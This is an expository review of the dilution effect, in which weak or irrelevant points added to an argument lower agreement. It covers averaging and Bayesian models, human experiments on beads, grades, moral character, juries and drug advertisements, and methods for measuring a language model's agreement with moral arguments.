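# Padding Moral Arguments with Weak or Irrelevant Points: The Dilution Effect in Humans and Language Models

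## What padding is and how an added point could change agreement

Padding is material added to an argument that gives little or no further reason to accept its conclusion. Lawyers and students pad their arguments, and people can do the same when they write to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who wants a model to accept an ethical conclusion might add padding to one good reason. This could raise the model's agreement, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect could also depend on whether the padding comes before or after the good reason.

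People often judge a case weaker once someone adds weak or irrelevant material to it. Psychologists call this the dilution effect and have studied it for decades. Nobody seems to have published the matching experiment on language models, in which a researcher would hold one moral argument fixed, add points to it one at a time and measure agreement after each. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments on people and from similar experiments on models.

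### One argument, padded three ways

Maya has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way, she finds a man who has collapsed in an empty street. If she stays with him until the ambulance arrives, she will break her promise, but he will be much more likely to live. So it is right for her to break the promise.

A sentence added to this argument could make an irrelevant, redundant or weak point. "The restaurant has a green door" is irrelevant because it has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. "By staying, Maya could save his life" is redundant because it rewords a reason already in the argument. "Her friend has brought a book" is weak. It is a new reason and gives the conclusion some support, since a friend with a book loses less by waiting, but nobody would break a promise for that reason alone.

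Psychologists often call information diagnostic if it makes one answer more probable than another, and nondiagnostic if it doesn't. The green door is nondiagnostic and the book is slightly diagnostic. The sentence about saving his life is harder to classify, because it would be highly diagnostic to someone who heard it first but adds nothing for a reader of the full argument. Whether a sentence is padding therefore depends on what came before it and on the conclusion. If the question were how annoyed the friend will be, the book would be one of the better reasons. The first dilution experiments used irrelevant details, and *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) extended the idea to points that are relevant but weak.

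### Measuring a model's agreement

The simplest way to measure a model's agreement is to ask it the same yes-or-no question many times, such as whether it is right for Maya to break her promise, and record the share of yeses. The answers can differ because a model normally picks each word at random, in proportion to probabilities it has computed. If researchers turn that randomness down, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so they have to calculate the share across many different cases instead.

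Agreement counts are noisy in small samples. With 100 samples for each version of an argument, the difference between 80% and 74% agreement has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real fall of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 samples for each version, the standard error drops below 2 points, which is small enough to detect the fall.

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities can calculate agreement without sampling answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, agreement is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. This method detects shifts too small to show up in a count of sampled answers. It works less well for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the final probabilities depend on reasoning that changes from run to run.

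The other option is to ask for a rating, say from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly right). A rating measures how right or wrong a choice is judged to be, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't. A model could answer yes every time and still rate Maya's choice at 70, so a rating of 70 is a different finding from 70% yes answers.

### Adding and averaging

On the commonsense view of argument, each supporting point adds its own amount to agreement, so a weak point can never lower it. Suppose a judge starts at 50 on the scale and the point about the man's life adds 20, making 70. The point about the book might add 3 more, for 73, and the one about the green door adds nothing. Repeating the point about the man's life adds nothing if the judge notices the repetition, and another 20 if the judge doesn't. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, note that research on one-sided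 persuasion has mostly taken this view for granted, as a rule of "the more the better".

Averaging works differently. The American psychologist Norman Anderson developed the standard version, in which a judgment R is a weighted average of everything the judge has to go on:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the position on the scale that an item supports, and each w is the weight the judge gives that item. Item 0 is the judge's opinion before hearing anything. *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model* (Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto, 2010) traces this item to a 1959 paper by Anderson, where it stood for a person's opinion before a message arrived. Anderson gave it its own weight only later.

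In Maya's case, the judge starts at 50 with a weight of 1, and the strong argument has a value of 90 and a weight of 2, so the formula gives a judgment of (50 + 180) / 3, or 76.7. Adding the book, with a value of 60 and a weight of 1, lowers the judgment to 290 / 4, or 72.5. Adding the green door instead of the book lowers it to 70, because the door favours neither side and so has a value of 50, also with a weight of 1. If the added point is instead a repeat of the strong argument that the judge takes for a new one, the judgment rises to 82.

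The book supports the conclusion, and heard alone it would move the same judge from 50 to 55. It lowers the judgment here only because its value, 60, is less than the 76.7 that the judge had already reached. Under averaging, a new point raises or lowers the judgment depending on whether its value is above or below the current opinion.

Psychologists have applied the same rule to moral judgment. Birnbaum (1972) describes the theory with the example of pocketing a tip and poisoning a dog. If the theory is right, people rate each act separately and then average the two ratings, so they should judge someone who did both less harshly than someone who only poisoned the dog.

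People probably don't compute weighted averages in their heads. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, proposed a simpler mechanism that produces judgments that look like averages. People take in information one piece at a time, and at each step they move their current opinion part of the way towards the value of the new piece.

She tested this on 80 students, who played machinists deciding what maintenance, if any, a milling machine needed, based on samples of ten parts. They saw two samples in a row and gave a rating after each. In the key trials, both samples favoured the same verdict, one more strongly than the other. Between 86% and 92% of revisions, depending on the group, went towards that verdict when the stronger sample came second, but only 25% to 35% did when the weaker sample came second. Adding weaker evidence for a verdict therefore usually failed to raise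 confidence in it.

The step-by-step version also gives a reason to expect a weak point's placement to matter, whereas order makes no difference in the plain formula. Suppose a judge always moves halfway towards each new point. Starting from 50, the judge moves to 70 on the strong argument alone. If the book comes afterwards, the judgment drops to 65. If the book comes first, the judgment rises to 55 and then to 72.5 after the strong argument, which is higher than with the strong argument alone. Lopes found that final ratings leaned towards the later sample, clearly in one of her two experiments but only for some participants in the other, so this example exaggerates a real tendency.

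### Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence. In its odds form, the new odds of a conclusion equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

If the odds that Maya should break her promise start out even, a strong argument with a ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. Adding the book, with a ratio of 1.2, raises them to 4.8 to 1, or 82.8%. The green door has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Repeating the strong argument in different words also changes nothing, because the judge already has that reason. A judge who mistook the repeat for an independent reason would multiply by 4 twice and reach 94.1% instead of 80%.

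On a logarithmic scale this multiplication becomes addition, so a Bayesian judge in effect adds up the points, counting only the new information in each. This differs sharply from averaging. Lopes points out that neutral information should leave a Bayesian judgment unchanged, whereas earlier experiments had found that people's judgments moved back towards the middle after they received some.

Applying the theorem to ethics requires a big assumption, that a claim like "it is right to break the promise" has a probability of being true. The ratios above are also assumed, because nobody can look up how often good reasons turn up for false moral claims. They show what a consistent judge would do with them, but not whether they are correct.

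### When a weak point counts against the conclusion

Weak support can give a rational judge reason to lower an opinion. For example, a reference letter that praises only a mathematics student's punctuality will not get him admitted. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) shows how this fits with Bayes' theorem. The letter gives the reader evidence that the student is punctual and that his teacher has not mentioned his mathematics. A teacher who knew he was good at mathematics would want to say so. The omission is therefore more likely if he is bad at it than if he is good, which makes it evidence against him. In the paper's notation, with h for "he is good" and n for "no mention", the effect requires P(n|h) < P(n|not h).

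A tutor who meets a student once a term might well say nothing about his mathematics either way, so the tutor's silence on it should mean little. Harris and colleagues tested this with 95 undergraduates, who rated from 0 to 100 whether an applicant called James should get a place to study mathematics. They then read that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. This remark lowered the ratings when it came from his mathematics teacher but had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. One group had first read the teacher's warm account of James's mathematical ability, which brought their average rating to 77.5, and the same remark then raised their ratings.

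That last result counts against averaging, which predicts that a weak point such as punctuality will make the judgement less favourable when it follows strong praise. Harris and colleagues suggest that averaging may be partly a product of unfamiliar laboratory tasks, such as those with coloured chips in bags, and that people do better with material they know. This was one small experiment with one applicant, but a moral argument is more like a reference letter than like a task with coloured chips.

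In Maya's case, faint praise would work by revealing that the speaker has no second strong reason. Someone who stops after the strong argument may just be brief, but someone who goes on and offers only the book has shown that they have nothing better to add. Suppose a speaker with a sound case would fail to find another strong reason 35% of the time, and a speaker with an unsound case 60% of the time. The failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58. Multiplying that by the book's own ratio of 1.2 gives a combined ratio of 0.7. The odds drop from 4 to 2.8, and belief falls from 80% to 73.7%.

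So an unbiased judge can produce what looks exactly like the dilution effect. But a ratio of 0.7 after a strong argument makes sense only if the listener expected several strong arguments. Among the students who had already read the strong praise, the weak remark helped, because the important information was no longer missing. Expecting several strong arguments may be fair to a barrister or a political campaign, but in Maya's case, where one life is reason enough, 0.7 looks too low.

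A rival explanation of why weak support backfires does not involve the speaker. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman ran five experiments on what they named the weak evidence effect: people given weak evidence for a prediction think it less likely than people given no evidence. One question, as Brown University (2011) described it, was whether a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit thought this less likely than people who did not, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour.

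The weak evidence effect persisted when participants had money at stake. In an experiment on the 2010 midterm elections, some people read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in a close race. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) puts the number of participants at 98. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the Republicans won the House. Those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble on a Republican win. Fernbach and his co-authors think that people focus on the cause in front of them and forget the others, while people given no evidence come up with better reasons of their own.

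The forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces their paper's abstract, which reports that one experiment ruled out the faint-praise explanation. Several commenters were unpersuaded. They argued that people usually give their best evidence for a claim, so weak evidence is a fair sign that nothing stronger exists.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) later found support for the commenters' side. In its game, two contestants could see five sticks hidden from a judge, and each could reveal one. One contestant earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks were long on average, the other if the judge decided they were short. Participants first said which stick they thought a contestant would show, and then played the judge. Of the 723 who completed the task, 67% expected contestants to lead with their strongest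 stick. When these people saw a stick that only just favoured the contestant's side, their belief in that side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' belief stayed at 50.1.

This split is hard to explain if people merely neglect other causes. But Barnett and colleagues measured expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. Their model of suspicious listeners also fitted the data only slightly better than a rival in which any evidence below some minimum strength counts as negative. Both explanations could easily be true, with suspicion applying to arguments from people with an agenda and neglect of other causes applying to predictions about cars and elections.

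The weak evidence effect is only indirectly related to padding, because it compares a weak point with no point, whereas padding accompanies a strong one. The faint-praise argument applies more directly, and it makes the supposed source of a case important. If a prompt presents Maya's case as the work of an advocate, a model can infer something from the advocate's choice to include a point as weak as the book. An unsigned list of considerations gives much less basis for that inference.

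### Disruption

In the adding, averaging and Bayesian updating accounts, the judge weighs the new sentence as a reason. A language model's answers may also change through disruption, where extra text makes the model less reliable, whatever the text is about.

A simple model of it needs only two numbers. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the conclusion before the addition, and suppose that the addition turns a share q of all answers into coin flips. The undisturbed answers contribute (1 − q)p to the new agreement, and half of the coin flips land on "yes" and contribute q/2:

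p′ = (1 − q)p + q/2

With q at 0.2, agreement of 80% falls to 74%. That is almost the same as the suspicious Bayesian's 73.7%, and a researcher who saw only the verdicts could easily report a dilution effect. If agreement starts at 30%, the same disruption raises it to 34%, so the padding seems to have persuaded the model a little. The disruption causes both changes without the model weighing anything.

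Starting from a low level of agreement doesn't distinguish disruption from averaging, because averaging in a point with a value of 50 also raises low agreement. Disrupted answers also don't have to split evenly between "yes" and "no". Under the same q, agreement would fall from 80% to 64% if the model always answered "no" when disrupted, and rise to 84% if it always answered "yes".

Ratings can distinguish averaging from disruption. Suppose that a model rates Maya's choice at 76.7 every time, and that adding the green door lowers the mean to 70. If the model averages, every rating falls by 6.7 points. Disruption can produce the same mean if three quarters of the ratings stay at 76.7 and the rest scatter over the whole scale, with a mean of 50. The median therefore falls to 70 under averaging but stays at 76.7 under disruption. Real ratings will be noisier, but this difference should still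 be detectable if the noise is moderate. It can't be detected from yes-or-no verdicts on a single case.

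## Irrelevant details in human judgments of ability, probability and moral character

### Beads from two boxes

Dilution is easiest to see in a task with a provably correct answer. In 1975 the psychologist James Shanteau ran such a task with two boxes of beads. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and Box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that the box was A. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports the estimates for one sequence of draws: white, white, white, red, white, red. The average estimate fell from 69.3% after two beads to 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six.

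If the boxes were equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives 84.5% at all three points. A white bead is 7/3 times as likely to come from Box A as from Box B, and the reverse is true of a red bead. Two white beads therefore raise the odds of Box A to 49 to 9. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so the last four beads should have made no difference. Participants' first estimates were too low, and each uninformative pair moved them further from the right answer.

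The decline is about as large as averaging predicts. If every pair of beads carries the same weight and an uninformative pair has a value of 50, an averaging formula that matches the first two estimates predicts 61.0% for the third. Lopes's step-by-step version predicts 60.2%. The actual estimate is halfway between them, so we can't tell from this sequence which version is better.

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Troutman and Shanteau (1977) also found that uninformative samples pulled estimates towards 50%. But a white bead and a red bead differ somewhat from the green door in Maya's case, because each bead is informative and the pair is neutral only because the two cancel. Someone who overweighted the latest red bead would also lower the estimate, without treating irrelevant information as relevant.

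### Predicting grades from study hours

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the dilution effect in 1981, when they studied predictions about people. In one of their tasks, described in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), participants who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about his grades. Their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically so, when they also learned an irrelevant detail, such as how many plants he kept.

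Tetlock and Boettger ran their own version with 160 undergraduates. The student, Robert, again studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and participants predicted his grade point average, which is normally on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers told them to answer 3.0, roughly the average at their university, if they had no useful information. Some participants also read irrelevant details, for example that Robert was cheerful, that his friends thought him honest and that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month.

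The researchers counted a detail as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students had rated it useless for predicting grades. Another group confirmed that the details were still useless when combined. A third group checked that the details did not suggest an average student, because if they had, moving the prediction towards 3.0 might have been sensible.

Half the participants answered in private, and the other half expected to explain their impressions afterwards in a recorded interview. In a second task, participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the neutral point. The table shows how far the average answer was from the neutral point in each task. Each figure is based on 20 students.

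| Task and setting | Relevant facts only | With irrelevant details | With more facts on the same side | With facts on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, private | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Grades, interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Child abuse, private | 2.35 | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| Child abuse, interview expected | 2.55 | 0.45 | 3.65 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant details reduced the effect of Robert's study hours by 45% among students who answered in private and by 82% among those who expected an interview. When the extra facts supported the same conclusion, students who expected an interview gave more extreme answers than those who answered in private, so the expectation did not simply make them cautious. Even in private, more facts on the same side made the average answer slightly more extreme, though not by a statistically reliable amount, so longer descriptions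 did not automatically produce milder judgments.

The students also wrote down their thoughts, and those who expected an interview tried hard to find a use for the details. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional sport that he had plenty of energy and would do well. A judge who has to justify an answer may therefore be worse at ignoring padding, at least when the judge can imagine how the padding might matter.

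Nisbett and his co-authors explained dilution with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles a typical weak student, but he resembles one less if he also plays tennis and collects houseplants.

Peters and Rothbart (2000) followed this idea further in two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They concluded that the original details had diluted predictions because they fitted the stereotype badly, and that better-fitting details could remove or even reverse the effect. On this account, neat handwriting might strengthen the prediction that a hard-working student will get good grades, even if it has nothing to do with grades. Whether padding hurts a case would then depend on which irrelevant points someone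 chose.

It is also unclear which judgment is mistaken. Nobody knows the correct prediction for a student who studies 31 hours a week, so the prediction made without the irrelevant details could be wrong. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments, but their participants judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence fairly accurately and overestimated the relevant evidence when it appeared alone. Irrelevant details may likewise have corrected an exaggerated judgment in some of the studies of students and patients, but not in Shanteau's bead experiment, where the first estimate was already too low.

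### Judging good and bad people

McHugh and Igou (2025), in *The Moral Dilution Effect*, extended this research to moral judgment. In four studies with 2,535 participants in total, people read a description of a person and judged that person's moral character. Some descriptions contained only diagnostic facts, meaning facts that showed the person to be morally good or bad, while others also included nondiagnostic facts.

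Irrelevant information led people to judge bad characters less harshly and good characters less favourably. The effect was more robust for bad characters, so an argument that someone behaved badly may be easier to dilute than an argument that someone behaved well. This is a guess, because the participants judged people rather than arguments.

A rival explanation is that ordinary details make a villain seem more human, so people judge the villain more leniently. McHugh and Igou showed that this did not cause the effect. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for good characters, since seeing a good person as more human gives people little reason to think less of them.

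McHugh and Igou predicted dilution from the representativeness heuristic. A description that contains only bad behaviour matches most people's idea of a bad person, and neutral facts weaken the match. Averaging also predicts dilution, because a neutral fact pulls the average toward the middle of the moral scale. The two explanations make different predictions about facts that are irrelevant but typical of bad people. Representativeness predicts little or no dilution from these facts, because they should preserve the match. Averaging still predicts some dilution if people give them a neutral value.

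These studies are closer to ethics than the work on grades, and they are far larger than Tetlock and Boettger's. But judging a person is a different task from judging an argument. Robert's tennis is a fact about Robert, so it becomes part of what people are judging. The green door is not a fact about Maya's choice, so a reader can dismiss it as irrelevant without discounting the rest of the argument. An argument also states its conclusion, and the reader can check each sentence against it, whereas nobody can say in advance which facts belong in a judgment of someone's whole character.

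Dilution could therefore be weaker for arguments than for people. But it might be just as strong if readers judge a whole argument by how much it resembles a typical good one. A sentence about a door would then make Maya's argument look less like a good one, much as the detail about houseplants made the student look less like a poor student.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

Some experiments suggest that people can ignore neutral evidence if they revise their opinion after each piece of evidence. LaBella and Koehler (2004) asked people to judge which urn a sample came from. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, participants who revised their estimates this way largely ignored the neutral evidence and showed no dilution effect. But Hotaling and colleagues list the same paper among the replications of the effect, so dilution presumably appeared when participants saw the evidence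 in some other way, perhaps all at once.

Updating in steps isn't enough to prevent dilution, because Shanteau's participants also gave an estimate after every two beads and their estimates still fell. The wording or content of the neutral evidence might matter more. Albertazzi and colleagues tested this with 379 people at the University of Siena.

In the main version, participants read that one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts in a small town. Over ten rounds they received clues and moved a slider to show how likely each suspect was to be guilty. They earned more money the closer they came to the truth. The instructions gave the probabilities for each round: 45% for a clue that named the real thief, 30% for one that named the innocent suspect and 25% for one that named neither. The third kind of clue was equally likely whoever was guilty, so it should not have changed their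 estimates. One such clue was that the mayor had offered a large reward, and another was that the thief had taken an antique necklace.

A second group read the same story but was told there was no new information instead of being given the irrelevant clues. A third group faced the same problem with coloured balls drawn from an urn, where a white ball was equally likely under either answer.

Participants in the main group changed their estimates by an average of 14.2 percentage points after an irrelevant clue, 10.3 points after a white ball and 5.1 points after a no-information message. These averages count rises and falls alike. The last one is a baseline for how much answers change when people simply have another chance to respond.

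Many of the changes were to exactly 50%. Suppose someone has seen three more clues against the first suspect than against the second. Each clue multiplies the odds by 0.45 / 0.30, or 1.5, so the odds are about 3.4 to 1 and the correct estimate is 77%. Someone who then hears about the mayor's reward and answers 50% has discarded all the earlier evidence. Changes to 50% were 15 to 28 percentage points more common after irrelevant clues than after no-information messages when one suspect was ahead by one to four clues.

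Albertazzi and colleagues also worked out which of four rules best described each participant. In the main group, 36.7% of people best fitted the rule of updating sensibly on real clues but resetting to 50% on irrelevant ones. The same rule best fitted 21.6% of those who saw coloured balls from an urn and 8.9% of those who received no-information messages. The difference between the irrelevant clues and the no-information messages is the best-supported result. The story also produced more resets than the urn at each level of evidence, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

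The resets seem to have been real changes of mind. When a participant reset and then received an informative clue, the next answer was close to what Bayes' theorem would give someone starting from 50%. In the main group, it was an average of 18.9 points away from what the theorem would give someone starting from the participant's opinion before the reset.

This differs from averaging, in which everyone moves part of the way towards the middle, but the two can produce the same group average. If a third of participants fall from 77% to 50% and the others don't move, the average drops to 68%, as it would if everyone had fallen by nine points. Most of the classic results are group averages, so they may come from a minority who reset and a majority who ignored the padding.

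For a person who resets to 50% after an irrelevant clue, the clue's effect depends on its position. It lowers the estimate from 77% to 50% if it follows three informative clues, but has no effect at the start, when the estimate is still 50%. The experiment did not directly test this prediction of the resetting rule, since the clues came in random order.

Resets would also hurt a speaker who pads their own case and help one who wants to stop others from reaching a conclusion. Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who waited until they were 95% sure of one answer before acting. Those who received irrelevant clues needed a median of 74 signals, compared with 42 for those who received no-information messages. The researchers point out that someone could cause such a delay using only true statements, which fact-checkers would not flag.

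Some of the "irrelevant" clues may not have been easy to dismiss. In one, an anonymous letter-writer claimed responsibility for the burglaries, and in another, a witness had seen a suspicious van. Both hint at a third culprit, although the task's rules excluded one. The researchers suggest that the clues may have made participants doubt that the stated probabilities were complete. This explanation is less convincing for the clue about a reward from the mayor. It would help to know whether the plainly useless clues caused as many resets as the suggestive ones.

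### The conversational explanation

People usually mention things for a reason, so when an experimenter tells participants that Robert plays tennis, they may reasonably assume that the detail is relevant to his grades. Dilution would then come from the ordinary rules of conversation, and it might disappear when nobody has chosen the details for the listener.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found support for this with judgments of a product. Irrelevant information weakened the effect of good or bad information about the product, as usual, but not when participants were warned beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The warning gave them reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. Igou and Bless claimed only that conversation explains part of the dilution effect.

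Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, reached a different result in three experiments with 259 participants. Explicit instructions to separate useful from useless information did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants actively removed the useless items before making their judgment. If people diluted their judgments because they trusted the experimenter, permission to discard information should have been enough to prevent the effect.

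The two findings can be reconciled. People who are warned that some of the information may be irrelevant can infer that the experimenter has broken the rules of conversation. This is less clear to people who are only told to sort the information, and a trusting participant could sort carefully and still find a use for everything. But Kemmelmeier's result shows that paying attention to relevance does not reliably prevent dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's students, who thought hardest about the details when they expected an interview, are further evidence of this.

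Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to stop participants from treating the evidence as something the experimenter was telling them. They recruited 200 people online to act as jurors in a shortened version of a real case from Paris, and kept the 185 who had not rushed. The defendant, Siem, was accused of an assault that had led to a man's death. Participants rated how likely he was to have committed it, then read that he had argued with the victim over drugs and threatened him several times. Half also read that Siem took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. For some participants, a reliable witness reported the threats and an unreliable one the strides and clothes, while for others the statements had no named source.

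With witnesses, belief in Siem's guilt rose from 59.0 to 66.3 on a 100-point scale when participants read only about the threats. It fell from 62.7 to 61.3 when they also read about his walk and clothes. Without witnesses, belief rose by 9.3 points when participants read only about the threats and by 4.8 points when they also read the other details. Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on the information coming from the experimenter.

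The evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the version without witnesses, the two groups finished at almost the same level, 69.9 and 69.2. The increases differed because one group started higher, before either had read the added statements. Jurors could also still assume that testimony is relevant, since lawyers and judges are supposed to keep useless testimony out. A juror who hears about Siem's clothes might reasonably wonder what they have to do with the case.

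A second experiment asked 100 people to predict how strongly a jury would believe in Siem's guilt. They expected belief to be 71.6 when a reliable witness described the threats, and 63.8 when an unreliable witness also remarked on Siem's clothes. There was no such fall when the witnesses swapped roles, which Madsen and colleagues take as a sign that irrelevant information does less harm when it comes from a reliable source. But participants expected the unreliable witness's account of the threats to lower belief in Siem's guilt, so there was no rise for the irrelevant remarks to dilute.

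Experiments without language are a better test of whether the rules of conversation cause dilution. Hotaling and colleagues showed 19 students blends of two faces and asked whether each blend belonged to the Jones family or the Smith family. They varied the top and bottom halves separately, so that one half could look strongly like a Jones and the other only slightly. Students were less accurate with both halves than with the strong half alone, even though the weaker half favoured the same family. The loss was greater when the halves were separated on the screen. The rules of conversation are unlikely to explain this, because nobody was telling the students anything. Averaging doesn't fully explain the results either, because students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one.

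Some participants in the Siena experiment went back to 50% after seeing a white ball, even though the instructions stated that a white ball was equally likely under either answer. So the conversational assumption of relevance probably strengthens dilution in some settings without being its only cause.

That assumption could matter more for arguments than it did in the laboratory, because people who make an argument choose what to put in it. Someone who reads about the green door in Maya's case may look for a hidden connection, as Tetlock and Boettger's students did with Robert's tennis. Or the reader may treat the door like faint praise and infer that there was nothing stronger to say.

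## Weak arguments added to strong ones in human persuasion

Houseplants, tennis and bright clothes were irrelevant to the questions people were answering. Padding in a real argument is more often relevant but weak, like the point in Maya's case that her friend has brought a book. In some experiments on such points, weak arguments made a strong one less persuasive, but in others people agreed more when they read more arguments, even bad ones.

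### One strong argument with several weaker ones

In four German-language experiments, Obermaier and Koch had people read a short text in favour of a project. Some read one strong argument, and others read three or four weaker arguments followed by the strong one. Participants then rated the project on scales such as "not useful" to "useful", and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

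The first experiment, with 153 people, was about renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would reduce energy use and air pollution. The weaker ones were that the centre would get an extra window, better foyer lighting and new terrace tiles. The second experiment, with 172 people, was about a railway line. The strong argument was that new track would cut half an hour from a 90-minute journey, and the weaker ones were that the ride would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration.

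Participants in these two experiments rated the strength of the arguments only afterwards. For the other two, students rated the arguments beforehand, with 30 rating 16 arguments for renovating a swimming pool and 55 rating 21 arguments for an annual health check for young adults. The main experiments had 118 and 123 participants.

The strong argument for the health check was that it could detect heart disease early. One group read this argument with three weak ones, including a free video about cholesterol and a break from the daily routine. Another group read it with three moderately strong ones, such as savings for the health system and tips on diet.

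The table lists the five comparisons by the average strength of the added arguments, rated from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong).

| Added arguments | Strength of added arguments | Attitude with strong argument alone | Attitude with added arguments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health check, moderate | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.51 |
| Cultural centre | 3.21 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.34 |
| Railway line | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.28 |
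| Swimming pool | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.28 |
| Health check, weak | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |

Added arguments helped when their average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, and hurt when it was below 3. Their strength explains the results better than the gap between them and the strong argument, which was Obermaier and Koch's first explanation. They had suggested that the arguments about the cultural centre were too close to the strong one to dilute it. But the gap was similar for the moderate arguments for the health check (1.20 points) and the weaker arguments for the railway (1.31 points), and one set helped while the other hurt.

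The three falls are modest, between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Two-tailed tests on the published averages give p-values of about 0.08 for the railway and 0.04 for each of the other two. None of these results is strong evidence by itself, but three falls in three experiments are hard to dismiss as chance.

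Obermaier and Koch describe the falls as averaging, but their numbers fit adding just as well if a weak argument can count against its own conclusion. In the first two experiments, a further group that read only the weaker arguments had an average attitude of 3.49 towards the cultural centre and 2.70 towards the railway. If people who had read no arguments would have been at 3, the middle of the scale, the strong argument for the railway was worth +0.75 and the weaker ones −0.30. Adding therefore predicts 3.45 for the two together, and the actual figure was 3.47. On the same assumption, adding predicts 4.37 for the cultural centre, and the actual figure was 4.22.

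The starting point of 3 is an assumption, because the researchers did not measure attitudes without any arguments. But it makes sense that the weaker railway arguments would put people off. Someone who hears that an expensive project will make the ride a bit quieter may infer that there is no good reason for it, as with faint praise. The order of the arguments also supports this reading, because the weak ones always came first. In the step-by-step version of averaging, a mildly favourable point heard first should slightly raise the final judgment.

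The finding that moderate arguments help conflicts with earlier work. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2016), in *"Top 10" reasons*, studied lists that government agencies and a non-profit organisation had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. The lists combined strong reasons with mildly strong ones, and across four studies the mildly strong reasons made the lists less persuasive. When 20 people rated the importance of one set of reasons, the strong and weaker ones differed by about half a standard deviation, a smaller gap than in the cultural centre experiment, where the extra arguments helped.

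The format could explain this. Someone who lists the "top 10" reasons claims that they are the best available, so a mediocre entry suggests that the writer ran out of good ones. A politician who mentions new terrace tiles doesn't make that claim.

### Serious and minor side effects

American drug advertisements list common minor side effects along with the serious ones. In six experiments with 3,059 people, Sivanathan and Kakkar tested whether listing the minor ones makes the serious ones seem less bad. A minor side effect is a weak argument that a drug is risky.

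In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe (5.43 versus 5.62 on a 7-point scale). They also remembered slightly more of the serious side effects, so they had not just stopped paying attention. When the researchers pooled their experiments, the average fall in rated severity was 0.285 standard deviations.

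In an experiment on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, people who read the longer list of side effects also thought the drug safer to take, rating it 3.47 instead of 3.14 out of 7. An extra side effect can't make a drug safer, so at least that answer looks like a mistake. The severity ratings may not be a mistake, because someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are might answer for the typical one on the list, and adding dry mouth does make the typical one milder.

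Sivanathan and Kakkar also found a way to remove the effect. They described an invented sleeping pill that could cause memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. Adding headache and dry mouth to the list lowered the pill's severity rating from 5.85 to 5.52, but printing the serious side effects in larger, bold red type brought it back to 5.84. They argue that the type led people to give the serious side effects more weight in their average.

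A separate test with 200 people compared lists that put the minor side effects first with lists that put them last. The ratings, 5.62 and 5.72, did not differ significantly. But the margin of error was about 0.28 either way, nearly as large as the dilution effect in most of these experiments, so the test rules out only a large effect of order.

The longer lists changed people's judgment of the risk more clearly than their interest in the drug. In three of the experiments, the longer lists had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug.

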